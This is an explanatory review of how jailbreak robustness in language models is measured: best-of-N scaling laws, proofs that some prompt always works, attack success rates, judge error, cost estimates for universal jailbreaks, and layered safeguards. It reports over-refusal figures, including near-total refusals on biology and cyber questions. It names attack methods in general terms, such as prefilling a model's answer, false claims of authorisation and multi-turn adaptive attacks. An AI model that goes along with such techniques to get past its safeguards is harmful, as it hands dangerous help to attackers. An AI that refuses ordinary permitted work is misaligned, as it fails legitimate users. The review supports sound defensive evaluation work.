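If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it still hasn't worked after k tries is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. Yet when researchers average over many prompts, the failure rate often falls more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that both can be true because the average includes some prompts with an extremely small p. The easy prompts succeed early, and after that the curve depends on the prompts that rarely succeed. The paper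 found the spread of success rates needed to produce a power law in mathematics problems and in 159 harmful requests put to leading AI systems of the time.

A tester can use a small test to predict how often a large attack would succeed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the success rates of different requests follow a flexible curve called a Beta distribution. They fit the curve to 100 samples and predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that some models that look robust on a single try become much less robust over repeated tries, so two models with the same score on a one-shot test may not be equally safe.

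*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the growth follows a power law. Biroli attacked five open models with 400 harmful requests, making small random changes to each request and sampling the answers. Under a power law, ten times as many attempts would always divide the remaining refusals by the same factor, but in these data the factor grew. Near the start of an attack, a tenfold increase would have removed only about a fifth of the remaining refusals, whereas at a few hundred attempts it would have divided them by a hundred or more. Biroli fits the results with a model from the physics of glass, in which each request has its own barrier and each random change adds another of varying height. Fitted to at most 100 variations, this model predicted the refusals left after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2, while the method of Feng and colleagues was off by a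 factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

Other researchers had reported that the success rate climbs much faster after a very large number of attempts. Biroli thinks this comes from the size of the test set. Once attempts have succeeded on every request except the hardest, the curve of success against attempts depends only on that request. If so, a tester with a few hundred requests learns little about what a very persistent attacker could get, because that depends on requests harder than any in the set.

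Biroli also finds that a model whose barriers vary widely does worse against an attacker with few attempts but better against one with many, because some requests stay out of reach. That might suit a developer who cares much more about a few catastrophic requests than about the rest, provided those requests have the high barriers. The results need some caution because the models are small, most of the random changes required access to a model's internals, and the automatic judge was too quick to call answers harmful. In an audit of one model's answers, a human agreed with only 14% of the judge's positive verdicts. A stricter judge, whose verdicts held up 79% of the time, gave different barriers, but the shape of the growth was much the same.

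The same mathematics applies to a company that wants to know, before release, what will go wrong among billions of prompts when it has tested only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. A prompt that fails in a test may still have a small one. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

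1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one prompt produces a harmful output can be close to one even if the chance for each prompt, p, is tiny. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the largest p, so Jones and colleagues forecast the largest p in a much larger set of prompts than they test. They convert each p into the score −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to estimate the highest score in the larger set.

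The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a second model to write up to 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, but a simple test that found no failures would have given the developer no estimate. The method also worked reasonably well without an attacker. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of sets of instructions, like those a business might write for its assistant, and forecast how likely the worst of them would be to make it choose a power-seeking action in a multiple-choice question.

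The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which is plausible for ordinary use from one month to the next. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model, a case they did not study. An attacker who invents a new technique is drawing prompts from a different source, so a line fitted to the old source is of little use for predicting the results.

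### Proofs that some prompt always works

Several papers go further and prove that no amount of this kind of training can make a model safe against every prompt. The best known is by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved, and give the bad one a small weight α. The model starts out sounding almost entirely like the good writer. But every sentence in the prompt is evidence about which of the two is writing, and a sentence typical of the bad one shifts the odds towards it. After enough such sentences the bad writer dominates, however small α was. The length that guarantees this, in sentences, is

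(1/d) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where d measures how sharply a sentence tells the two writers apart and ε is how closely the model has to match the bad writer's behaviour. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and d between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, that works out at between one and seven sentences. Because α enters through its logarithm, a developer who makes the bad writer a thousand times rarer forces the attacker to add at most about a sentence and a half.

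The theorem requires α to be greater than zero. The solution of the RLHF objective meets this condition because it multiplies each probability by an exponential, which can shrink the probability but not remove it. Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF may help attackers in one respect. In their experiments, d was about five times as large for the RLHF-trained model as for the one without RLHF, which suggests that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

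The other assumptions are harder to accept. The theorem requires the bad writer to stay bad after any prompt, and the two writers to remain distinguishable however long the text gets. Nobody can separate the two writers in a real model, so the researchers used a copy trained to misbehave as a stand-in for the bad one. Prompts generated by this copy made a Llama 2 chat model misbehave after about three sentences, as the theory predicted. But the behaviours the researchers tested were a disagreeable personality and hostility to immigration, and a model can show both without giving correct instructions for anything dangerous. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate classifier that can block an answer.

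Su and colleagues reach a similar result, under the heading "Jailbreak is unavoidable", by dividing a prompt into a concept (what the person wants to know) and a query (how they ask). The attacker may change only the query. Training makes harmful answers less likely but still possible, and there are usually far more ways to write a harmful answer than there are safe answers in the training data. Under these conditions, an attacker who can shift the model's probabilities by a certain distance will probably get into the harmful region. However, the theorem assumes this distance, which is what we would most like to know. For a well-defended model, every query anyone thinks of might shift the probabilities only very slightly.

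*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives another proof of a conflict between safety and usefulness. It treats the model as a real-analytic function, a kind of smooth function whose values on one small region determine its values everywhere connected to it. If such a function matches one required pattern exactly on harmful inputs, it cannot match a different pattern exactly on harmless inputs in the same connected region. The result depends heavily on the match being exact, because these functions can come as close as one likes to different patterns on separate regions, and a very close match would satisfy a developer. The proof also works with continuous regions, whereas real prompts are strings of separate tokens.

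The proofs make it reasonable to expect that some successful prompt exists for any model that can still produce the harmful answer, but they don't show how hard that prompt is to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, and nobody can search more than a tiny fraction of them. If one in a hundred of the prompts a clever person would think of succeeds, an attacker can find one in an afternoon. If only one in ten billion succeeds, an attacker who can only guess will give up. Even though the theorems would still hold, making successful prompts a thousand times rarer would multiply that attacker's work by a thousand.

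## Attack success rates on test sets

The proofs don't show how hard it is to find a prompt that works, so researchers measure it. They take a list of harmful requests, rework each one with an attack technique, allow the technique a set number of tries, and have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the answers are harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests, or sometimes of tries, on which the attack worked.

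In the formal definition in *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares the answer with the original request. The judge is not given the reworked prompt, which may look nothing like what the attacker wants.

### Plain requests

A tester first needs to know how often a model gives a harmful answer when someone simply asks. Companies report this in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to a high share of single harmful requests and refused few harmless ones. The results in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were more mixed. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but the safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's own chat site improved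 its behaviour. So a newer model does not always refuse more reliably, and the same model can give harmful answers at different rates in different products.

In *A Safety Report*, researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere tested models from several companies. On standard safety benchmarks, GPT-5.2 had an average safe rate of 91.59% and Gemini 3 Pro had 88.06%. Those models are no longer the newest. The averages also cover more than refusals, so GPT-5.2's score does not mean that it answered 8% of requests for weapons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that developers of leading models rarely report results on shared benchmarks of this kind, which makes it hard to compare companies using their own documents.

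### Results under attack

The most current figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Gray Swan has tested 54 models with jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, some in a single message and some over a conversation. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, one attempt at chemical misuse had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological misuse, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

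If each attempt were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical misuse would have about a 50% chance of getting past Astra at least once in 50 tries, and about a 95% chance of getting past Neon.

Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests with cash prizes. In the contest that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, broke on 0.3% of attempts, and the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on 11.4%. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. The contest counts each message as an attempt, so someone who sends nine messages to prepare and succeeds with the tenth has a success rate of 10%.

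*Security Stress Test* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time, on topics that included chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak published for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one.

*Security Stress Test* reports a finding about one open-weight model, but closed models also vary widely in how well they resist attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models were jailbroken for under $300, while the other two withstood the attacks.

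Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-message attacks with attacks over longer conversations. They work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in customers worrying about unprotected models. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and made 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could change approach between messages. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and attacks over several messages succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time.

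| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

For Amazon's three Nova models, attack success rates were instead lower over several messages than with a single message, by almost 35 points for Nova Lite. Extra messages cannot protect a model by themselves, since an attacker can always stop after the first one. The reversal must therefore come from some other difference between the two tests, such as the techniques they used, and that difference may also explain part of the increases for other models. The success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast over several messages was 45 points lower with reasoning switched on than with it off.

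Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since. The single-message failures were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A test that counts a model's swearing as a successful attack will produce higher rates than one about chemical weapons, which is probably one reason Cisco's rates are much higher than Gray Swan's.

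### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a tester also has to measure over-refusal. XSTest, an older test, does this with 450 prompts. Some sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a computer program, and others are similar prompts that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

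Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. Its score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones about the same kind of harm. Refusing harmful requests gets more weight because the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, in areas such as weapons, child safety and offensive hacking. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response.

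Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker could. This is a sensible way to compare what an attacker would face, but a closed model may do better than an open one because of the filters around it, even if its trained refusals are no stronger.

A model that gets better at refusing harmful requests can also refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless requests.

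Filters can make a product much stricter than the model inside it. Anthropic measured very low over-refusal in Fable 5 itself on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, but the finished product passes requests on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, cites much higher figures from outside testers. The testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and the evaluators behind a test of long agentic tasks reported refusals on about 35% of them.

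These figures are compatible because most people's sessions never involve biology or cybersecurity. But the 5% average is of little use to a biologist. Anthropic says it reduced the number of false alarms in Fable 5.1.

### One try or hundreds

Two researchers can test the same model with the same requests and get very different success rates because one allowed more tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2, in which the new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and the established one on 31%. But the established attack got one answer per request, while the new one got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most harmful. With that many independent tries, even a request that works 1% of the time will almost always succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this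 to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

The new attack varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, a single answer was harmful about 20% of the time under nearly all of the settings. More random settings still raised the chance that at least one of 49 answers would be harmful. They made the model less likely to comply with many requests, but gave other requests that had almost no chance of success a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

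The researchers also put 160 requests from an earlier study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each without using any jailbreak technique, and it gave at least one answer judged harmful to 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about the same number of tries, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, researchers who report that a jailbreak succeeds within 50 tries should first measure how often the unmodified request succeeds within 50 tries.

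Xu and colleagues note that an attack can have a high success rate in one run and fail to reproduce it in the next. They therefore also score each attack on how stable its results are and whether it works on other models.

### Fixed attacks and people who adapt

Many tests replay a fixed collection of attacks, which makes them easy to repeat. If one of these attacks works, as the old jailbreak still did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is good evidence of a weakness. An attack's failure is much weaker evidence of safety, because the developer may have trained the model against that particular attack, and a real attacker would try something else.

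In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) showed how large the difference could be. They hired experienced testers to attack four defences that researchers had added to a small Llama 3 model. The testers used an ordinary chat window and had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests, with no limit on messages. If the first tester failed to get a full answer, a second sometimes started afresh. Other people and an automatic judge then checked the successes.

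Human testers succeeded on more than 70% of the requests against defences for which researchers had reported single-digit success rates under automated attacks. On the three defences where Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks themselves, the human success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of all six combined. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% of successes needed more than one message.

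The automated attacks also gave the wrong ranking of how well the defences resisted human attackers. A defence called Cygnet withstood the automated attacks better than one called RR, but the human testers broke Cygnet more often.

Unlike the automated attacks, the human testers could adapt, hold a conversation and spend half an hour on a request, and the experiment cannot show which of these advantages mattered most. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two rates. The defended model was also small, had no filters around it and is long out of date. On technical biology questions, thirty minutes proved too short because the testers had no biosecurity experience, and even with unlimited time they succeeded less often than on the general requests.

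### Which requests and answers count as harmful

A test set can inflate the success rate by including requests that a model is allowed to answer. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were supposed to break AI companies' rules, yet one of them asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Some of the "successes" in both the 83% and the 88% were therefore probably answers that a model should give.

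The judge also introduces errors. Early studies often just searched the answer for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success. One of the two data sets in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) consists of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. People had marked only 73 of these as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that looked only for refusals would have reported a success rate of 100% instead of 22%.

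Mu compared six automatic judges with human verdicts on this set and on a second one of 400 answers. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each. It agreed with people on 95.2% of the 330 answers and 92.3% of the 400. JailbreakBench, which uses a language model to give a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the 330. Its published scores imply that it marked 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, it would have reported a success rate of 26%, fairly close to the true 22%, despite misjudging 48 answers.

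The errors need not cancel elsewhere. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate a tester should expect to measure as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It makes different kinds of mistake on the two models, though, and so reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

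False alarms matter most for well-defended models. Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 1%, and the judge recognises every real success but wrongly counts 3.9% of failures as successes, as JADES did on the 330 answers. The measured rate would be about 4.9%, and most of the reported jailbreaks would not be real. Plain refusals are probably easier to recognise than those 330 answers, so the error may be smaller in practice. Even so, a tester who wants to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 3% one needs a very good judge or people to check the reported successes.

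Some tests give the judge more guidance. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate list of four to seven yes-or-no questions for each of 500 expert-written prompts on national security and public safety. Scale AI, which developed the test, has written over 1,010 prompts in all and keeps the rest private. The Artificial Analysis index includes an adapted version of FORTRESS.

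### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a bad answer. In 2025, researchers coined the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of ability that complicated attacks cause. A model that has to decode a disguised question and keep up an elaborate pretence may answer the question less well. A large enough jailbreak tax would help defenders, because the attacks that got past strong safeguards would yield poor answers.

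In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still holds. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced attackers, to five Claude models and gave the models multiple-choice tests in biology and other sciences. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length, and the strongest attack reduced its accuracy by 2%. Even when jailbroken, it did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

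Much of the difference came from the disguises. Opus 4.5 could decode messages that Haiku 4.5 could not read, the same pattern that Wei and colleagues had found with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The jailbreak tax was therefore real and still affects weaker models, but defenders can no longer count on it with the best ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on it when they argue that a model is safe to release. Their conclusion is more credible because they work at Anthropic, for which it is inconvenient.

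For each combination of jailbreak and test, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, so a less careful attacker would lose more performance. The tests also used multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than carrying out a long project. In a preliminary experiment on a task that required acting over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% of its performance on average. Across all the models, performance fell nearly twice as much on the test that needed the most reasoning as on the one that mostly required recalling facts. Facts are often available elsewhere, so jailbreaking may most degrade the kind of help that an attacker could not easily get without the model.

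### How many people would try, and what they would gain

A success rate doesn't measure how many people would attack the model in real life, because the tester decides which requests to include and how often to make them. If a thousand people each attack a model once and half the attacks succeed, they get about 500 harmful answers. A million people making one attempt each would get about 10,000 from a model on which 1% of attacks succeed.

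An attack success rate also counts all successes equally, regardless of what the attacker gains from them. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a grading framework in November. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to use, much as security engineers score software flaws.

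An attacker's gain from a jailbreak depends on what the model can do, which companies test separately. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. An attack that works 1% of the time against a model with that ability may be more dangerous than one that works 98% of the time against a model without it.

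## What it costs to break a deployed system, in money and expert hours

An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, so the money and expert time needed to find one are a better guide to a product's security than the success rate of a single attempt. FAR.AI has estimated the cost in dollars, and Britain's AISI has measured the hours of expert work.

### One toolkit, four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in the summer of 2026. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some can carry a harmful request by themselves, for instance inside a fictional document, while others disguise the text or add a false claim of authority. An attacker can combine them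 in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on the team picked another 500.

They also assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each one on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than four. The remaining combinations had to succeed on half of another 24 requests, and then on at least three quarters of the full 72. A combination that passed all three stages counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain.

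| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

Someone who asked without a jailbreak would hardly have noticed the difference. The researchers put each of the 360 requests to the models ten times this way, and Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. Of the 360 requests, Sol and Gemini each answered one at least once, and Grok answered 15 at least once.

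The expert's combinations were far more likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks, because the expert knew which building blocks to leave out. For Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and about 2%. But the expert mostly succeeded against the same models and domains as the random search, and did not break either of the two strong models.

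Newer models were not always harder to break. Grok 4.5 had fewer weaknesses in biology than Grok 4.3, but more universal jailbreaks overall in the random search. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, withstood all 1,500 combinations, as did their successors.

FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same attacks. Under the standard, no known or easily found combination of these techniques should reliably get a model to help with such weapons or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI calls this a floor because a model can meet it and still be vulnerable to other attacks. A model that doesn't meet it has a weakness that competitors have already addressed with defences they have described publicly.

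### How a jailbreak gets a price

The $58 is an average cost per universal jailbreak. FAR.AI divided its spending on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the random search against Grok must have cost about $3,700 in all. In the cyber domain alone, the average was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

That announcement also says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain. FAR.AI's own results contradict this, since neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The $58 pays for a jailbreak that works in at least one of the five domains.

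An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and would also want to be sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for a thrifty attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, spends about a hundred on any that looks promising, and stops at the first success. Roughly,

cost = price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The researchers then adjusted the result for near-duplicates, because fifty versions of one trick are one weakness. After this adjustment, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges again exclude biology, where the random search found none for either model. Cyber had been Grok's cheapest domain at $24 but became the most expensive of its four, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just good enough, and so counted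 for less in the second estimate. An attacker who skipped the quick check on eight requests would have paid far more, up to $6,200 for Gemini in cyber. The four models stayed in the same order however the researchers calculated the cost, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single price.

The $14,000 figure for the two strong models is calculated differently because FAR.AI had no successes to divide by. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of combinations work. At that rate or lower, an attacker searching at random would need more than 300 tries on average, which would cost an estimated $14,200 or more. The same $14,200 applies to Grok and Gemini in biology because the figure reflects how much testing FAR.AI did, so it cannot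 be used to rank the models that resisted every attempt.

It is also compatible with a great many undiscovered jailbreaks. If 0.3% of 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 of them.

The automatic judge may also have missed some successes. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, the judge had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not qualify as universal. In biology the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even a technique that always worked would score only 67%. The misses can't be that even, because the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, the zeros for biology are weaker evidence than the others. The judge's errors are less likely to explain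 the good results of Anthropic and OpenAI, because human reviewers' final verdicts on 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no successful jailbreaks.

All these prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took a team of specialists to build and which someone with only $58 would not have. The prices also don't account for whether the answers were correct, which FAR.AI did not check. On the other hand, the tests may understate how vulnerable well-defended systems are. FAR.AI left out every attack that adapts to the model's replies because such attacks cost more to run, but they are often the best way to break a well-defended system. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

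### Open-weight models in minutes

FAR.AI tested the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* reports that the model refused every direct harmful request, but that each of three jailbreak techniques succeeded on nearly all requests. Reusing an old public jailbreak took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time, inventing a user with special authorisation took about 45, and writing the beginning of the model's answer for it took about 150. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI judged the techniques "low-skill", but its own researchers carried them out, so the test does not show how long a beginner would have needed.

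Kimi K3.1 Pro gave a similar result in November. FAR.AI's Lukas Struppek reported that the model almost always refused direct requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them when the attacker began each answer with the same short opening. Both models have the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in much smaller models, whose refusals depended on the first few words of the answer.

The testers attacked DeepSeek's model through the company's own service, so the attack did not depend on the model being available to download. But DeepSeek cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

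### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute stages attacks on leading models, often together with the companies that make them. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Jailbreaking leading models had become harder. AISI tried to get help with biological misuse from two of them, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new technique. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

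This fortyfold increase comes from comparing two models in the domain that companies defend most heavily, and a filter for biology doesn't protect other domains. Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at AISI, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes.

AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability explaining about 10% of the variation. This fits the argument of Wei and colleagues that making models larger would not by itself make them safe.

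In 2026 the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They then tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs after each. They found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). These jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, and did not seem to reduce the model's ability.

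OpenAI published this on 9 July. In the week of 13 July, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found nothing.

Both results can be right because the tests differed. FAR.AI used fixed combinations of known techniques, whereas AISI's experts could study each failure and try something new. FAR.AI asked for text in a chat, while AISI also tested tasks in which the model took actions. OpenAI also gave AISI's testers help that real attackers don't have: they could read the reasoning of the system that checks answers, see the exact wording of the policy, and learn at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. For earlier biology tests, OpenAI had even switched off some defences so that AISI could examine others separately. By the time FAR.AI started, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, though AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

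An outsider would therefore probably need more hours, but an attack could still cost less than $14,200. At an assumed $300 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000. A skilled person who can watch the model and adapt may find in a day what a random search would take much longer to find.

In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. This jailbreak may be one of AISI's. Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, whose leaderboard had listed no universal jailbreak for that model a few days earlier.

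### Where the resistance comes from

FAR.AI recorded how often each company's service rejected a plain harmful request before the model produced any output. These rejections come from outside the model. The table averages FAR.AI's figures for its two sets of requests.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
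| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four services blocked most requests before they reached the model, and in which the random search broke none of the models. Gemini's service let every cyber request through to the model, and the search found universal jailbreaks there. This suggests that filters matter a great deal, although some doubt remains because the judge performed poorly in biology.

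Request filters alone do not explain which models resisted attack. Sol's service rejected almost no chemical requests at the filtering stage, yet Sol withstood the chemistry attacks. Its resistance must have come from trained refusals, or from a monitor that checks the answer as the model writes it. Grok's service rejected 39% of the chemical requests but was still cheap to break, perhaps because its filter recognised plain requests but not disguised ones.

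OpenAI describes several layers of safeguards around Sol. Small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content, the service pauses the output while another system determines whether to block the answer. Separately, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biology or cybersecurity topics, and a slower model then examines those conversations by reasoning about the policy. OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's conversations and may restrict or ban the user.

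No single layer is very reliable. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the two-stage monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of steps. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each step, the defences would have many chances to interrupt the attack, so the company worries most about universal jailbreaks. AISI's results are troubling because its jailbreaks lasted through long tasks.

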